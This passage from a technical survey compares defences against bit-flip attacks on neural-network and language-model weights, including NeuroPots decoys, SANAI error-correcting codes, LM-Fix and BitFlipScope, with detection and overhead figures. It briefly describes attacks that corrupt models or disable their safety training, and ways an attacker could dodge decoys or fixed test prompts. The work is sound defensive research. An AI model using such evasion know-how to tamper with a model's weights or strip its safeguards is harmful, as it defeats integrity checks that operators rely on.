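*Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* describes an older method that covers only the most sensitive weights. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) explain in *BitFlipScope* that this method uses a secret key to turn those weights into a binary code and raises an alarm if the code differs from the stored one in many places. It does not show which weights changed or repair them.

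Javaheripi and Koushanfar list its published results next to their own.

| Network | Attacks detected | False alarms | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 96% | 12% | 47 KB |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 4% | 302 KB |
| MobileNet-V2 | 100% | 6% | 26 KB |

The false alarms are odd, because a code computed from unchanged weights should never change. The method probably tries to distinguish attacks from harmless random flips, and sometimes mistakes random flips for an attack. HASHTAG counts any flip as a reason for an alarm, so the two false alarm rates probably measure different things.

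Neither paper tested weight encoding against RADAR. Judged on storage alone, weight encoding is hard to recommend, because it needed nearly six times as much storage as RADAR on ResNet-20 and 20 times as much as HASHTAG on MobileNet-V2.

### When the program needs to find the damage

NeuroPots plants a few decoy neurons to attract the attacker's bit flips, then checks only the weights attached to those neurons.

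Suppose a neuron has output o and feeds the next layer through a weight w. The defender multiplies the output by a factor γ, usually between 1 and 3, and divides the weight by γ. The product is still w × o, so the network behaves as before, apart from small rounding errors. But flipping the weight's MSB still changes it by 128 steps, and the network multiplies that change by γo instead of o, so the flip does γ times as much damage. The gradient for that weight is also γ times as large, which makes progressive bit search more likely to choose it.

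The program sums the decoy weights in each filter, a small block of weights that a convolutional layer applies to one input channel. If a sum changes, the program replaces that filter's decoy weights with a clean copy from protected memory. This restores the decoys exactly but doesn't correct bit flips elsewhere in the model.

Liu and colleagues ran 50 attacks of each type on six networks. They counted a repair as successful if accuracy came within three percentage points of the clean model's. The table gives averages over the six networks.

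| Attack | Attacks detected | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search | 100% | 90% |
| DeepHammer, with one flip per memory page | 100% | 85% |
| Four attacks designed to avoid likely decoys | 100% | 75–82% |

The method increased inference time by 1.1% to 9.7% and added 3.7 KB to 570 KB of storage. It needed 99 KB for ResNet-34, while RADAR's signatures would take about 11 KB with groups of 512 weights. Without retraining, the decoys reduced accuracy by 0.1 points on ResNet-20 and 1.9 points on MobileNet-V2.

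The decoys also make the network easier to break. Progressive bit search needed an average of 13 flips to ruin the original ResNet-20 and only 4 to ruin the one with decoys. This matters only when the repair fails, which happened about one time in ten even against the basic attack.

An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them, and the check will then detect nothing. As a second defence, Liu and colleagues made other sensitive neurons less sensitive. This raised the number of bit flips needed to ruin ResNet-20 from 14 to as many as 243, but this defence would not produce an alarm.

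Liu and colleagues found that NeuroPots detected more attacks and ran faster than either weight encoding or DeepAttest, which checks a fingerprint embedded in the weights. They did not compare NeuroPots with RADAR. The Crossfire tests on graph networks included both, and RADAR seems to have repaired the networks better.

RADAR is the safer default because it covers every 8-bit weight. NeuroPots leaves most weights unchecked, so it would miss a backdoor that avoids the decoys or an ordinary memory error in an unchecked weight. The main advantage of NeuroPots is that it can often restore a network to near its original accuracy without a full clean copy.

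### When the exact weights have to come back

Reloading is the simplest way to get exact weights back. When that is impossible, the defender needs an error-correcting code, which requires space for check bits. SANAI, by Rahaman and colleagues, protects only the most sensitive layers and hides their check bits in the low bits of the other layers, called carriers, so the model does not get any larger.

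The embedding changes the carrier weights, so the repair restores the edited model, not the original. The edit seems harmless in image networks, since accuracy without any bit flips stayed the same to two decimal places on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

#### How much of a model SANAI can protect

SANAI's stronger code adds 88 check bits to every 48 protected bits and can repair 12 errors among the 48. Protecting the top three bits of a weight therefore takes 3 × 88/48 = 5.5 check bits. Each carrier weight can hold five. If a share ρ of the weights is protected, the check bits fit when

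5.5ρ ≤ 5(1 − ρ)

so ρ can be at most 5/10.5, or about 48%. Rahaman and colleagues give this as the limit, but it applies only to three protected bits per weight. Their language-model tests protected four, which takes 7.3 check bits per weight and lowers the limit to about 41%. Above the limit, SANAI has to put some check bits in the protected layers themselves. In most tests, it protected between 10% and 40% of the weights.

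#### Results on image networks

SANAI can handle far higher error rates than zeroing can. The unprotected ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was no better than random guessing with 8% of its bits flipped. With SANAI, it kept 94.5% accuracy with 6% of its bits flipped and 93.1% with 12%, compared with 95.1% with no flips. ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell only from 82.8% to 80.9% with 12% flipped.

With SANAI, EfficientNet-B0 lost nearly ten percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 12%, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 lost almost eight on ImageNet. The abstract's claim that SANAI stays within about one point of clean accuracy up to 12% therefore doesn't hold for every network.

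In most of these tests, errors were also limited to the protected layers, leaving the carriers clean. When errors hit the carriers too, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 89.3% at 12%. The unprotected layers are the main weakness against a deliberate attack, as ResNet-18's failure on ImageNet showed.

#### Results on language models

For language models, each SANAI codeword covers the top four bits of 12 weights, and the code can repair up to 12 errors per codeword. An attacker who flips only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors in a codeword, so SANAI can repair any number of these flips in the protected layers.

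Rahaman and colleagues confirmed this with AttentionBreaker, an attack that searches for the most damaging sign bits. Ten flips reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.0% to 27.0%. The repair brought the score back to 71.0%, and did so again after 1.17 million sign flips. SilentStriker, an attack that makes the model's answers wrong while keeping its writing fluent, used 160 flips to lower the same model's score from 70.0% to 37.0%. SANAI also restored the model exactly after this attack.

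With 6% of bits flipped at random, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity stayed at 7.72, but its MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the drop to check bits that had to be stored in the protected layers.

SANAI depends on protecting the right layers. When it ranked layers by the size of their weights, it missed the small attention matrices that the attacks target, and the model collapsed as if it had no protection. Ranking layers with gradients prevented the collapse with as little as 10% of the weights protected. The language-model tests neither attacked nor protected the input embeddings and output matrix, which hold about an eighth of the weights in Llama-3-8B.

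#### What the 0.41% area figure covers

Rahaman and colleagues also designed a hardware checker for a small chip with an 8 × 8 grid of multipliers. The checker adds 0.41% to the chip's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, and it does not delay the computation. It detects any single flip in a block of 16 weights.

The checker only raises an alarm, so the 0.41% does not include repair. It also uses a weaker code than the software does. SANAI leaves repair to software because repairing weights on the chip would need a 140 KB buffer, and the circuit would silently write wrong values into 44–47% of the blocks with too many errors to correct.

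SANAI is the best option covered here for a device that must repair itself, is likely to have many errors and has no spare memory. If the defender has a few tens of kilobytes of secure memory, a Hamming code is simpler and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Checks designed for language models

#### LM-Fix

LM-Fix, by Tahmasivand and colleagues, checks the model's output rather than its weights. After each user's request, it runs a fixed test prompt through the model and compares the final layer's output with a stored copy. Any difference raises an alarm, and the program withholds the answer to the user until the test has passed.

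Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 single random bit flips into each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Longer test prompts detected more flips but took more time.

| Length of test prompt | Single flips detected | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

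According to its abstract, LM-Fix detects more than 94% of single flips. At 200 tokens, the average detection rate was above 94%, but half of the models were below 94%. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. LM-Fix also detected two published attacks, which use 5 to 25 flips to disable a model's safety training, every time they were tested.

LM-Fix checks the model's output on a test prompt, so it can detect several kinds of damage that a weight checksum misses. Computing the response uses the normalization weights, the scale factors and the matrix multiplication code, so a harmful change in any of these is likely to alter the output. RADAR's two-bit signature detects only about a quarter of random flips in 8-bit weights, and none outside them.

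A fixed-prompt test requires the output to match exactly, but small changes in how a GPU batches its work can alter the last digits, so the test should always run with the same software and batch size. Karamat and colleagues point out that a fixed prompt may not activate every part of the model, which an attacker could exploit. This problem is probably worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Keeping the prompt secret and using several prompts would help.

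LM-Fix has a low time overhead partly because it checks only once per response, which in the tests was up to 200 tokens long. At that interval, even the slow GPU version of RADAR would add only about 0.7% to Mistral-Nemo's running time, so LM-Fix is not clearly faster than a grouped checksum.

To repair the model, LM-Fix compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layers. It then finds the affected rows and columns of the weight matrix and solves linear equations for the original values. It treats the stored bits as integers, so rounding does not affect the result. LM-Fix can restore up to 50 weights per layer and was more than 100 times faster than reloading the full model.

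The reference data for repair is 1.9% to 5% of the model's size. For a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, this is 130 to 350 MB, far too much for on-chip memory, so the defender would have to keep it in ordinary memory and authenticate it before each repair.

#### BitFlipScope

Karamat and colleagues designed BitFlipScope to find and repair damage to a model after a failure, with or without a clean copy of the model.

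With a clean copy, the program runs both models on the same inputs and finds the first transformer block (one of a language model's repeated units) where their internal values diverge. It then hashes the matrices in the faulty part of that block to find the changed one and copies back the correct weights. This fully restored accuracy in every test.

When the program has no clean copy, it scales each block's contribution up and down by as much as 40% and measures how the model's error changes on a set of test questions. Scaling a damaged block has an unusually large effect. The method identified the damaged block in all eight single-flip tests, which covered four blocks in each of two models.

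The program then sets the damaged block's contribution to zero. The next table gives the MMLU scores.

| Model | Clean | After one flip | After zeroing the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

The repaired models are usable but clearly worse than the originals. Searching 32 blocks takes 64 to 256 evaluation runs, so this method is too slow for regular checks.

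#### Grouped checksums with zeroing at this scale

Neither LM-Fix nor BitFlipScope was tested against a grouped checksum. The only direct test among the works cited here is in *Rotated Robustness*, where all eight language models protected by RADAR failed within 100 flips of a progressive bit search.

The BitFlipScope results suggest that the number of zeroed weights was not the main problem in that test. Removing a whole block of Llama 3.2 3B, about 100 million weights, lowered the score by ten points, while a hundred groups of 512 contain only about 51,000 weights. Missed flips, or a few critical weights in the zeroed groups, are more likely causes. Until someone tests smaller groups, a third signature bit and protected copies of critical weights, a language-model operator should use a grouped checksum to detect corruption and find the damaged layer, then reload that layer.

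### The methods compared

The storage and time figures below come from different networks and hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | What it catches | What it locates | What it restores | Storage | Added time | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Lone MSB flips always; pairs and lower bits less often | A group, such as 512 weights | Most of the accuracy, by zeroing | 5.6 KB for ResNet-18 | 1.8% for ResNet-18 | Grouping and masking key |
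| HASHTAG | Any change to one weight; 255 in 256 larger changes | A layer | Nothing; reload | 1.8 KB for 7 layers of ResNet-18 | About 2 ms for ResNet-18 | Order of the weights and the hashes |
| SHA-256 | Any change present when it runs | Nothing | Nothing; reload | 32 bytes | 206 ms for 24.3 MiB | Nothing |
| Weight encoding | 96–100% of attacks tested | Nothing | Nothing; reload | 26–302 KB | No comparable figure | Encoding key |
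| NeuroPots | Attacks that hit a decoy | A filter's decoy weights | Exact decoy weights | 3.7–570 KB | 1.1–9.7% | Positions of the decoys |
| SANAI | Flips in the top bits of protected layers | Individual bits | Exact top bits, up to the code's limit | None | None for hardware detection; software repair is extra | Key for the grouping and check bits |
| LM-Fix | 91–99.8% of single random flips, with a 200-token prompt | Individual weights | Up to 50 exact weights per layer | Under 1 KB to detect; 1.9–5% of the model to repair | 1.0–7.7% | Preferably the test prompt |
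| BitFlipScope | Flips that clearly change the model's behavior | A block, or individual bits with a clean copy | Most of the accuracy, or exact weights with a clean copy | None, or a clean copy | 64–256 evaluation runs without a clean copy | Nothing |
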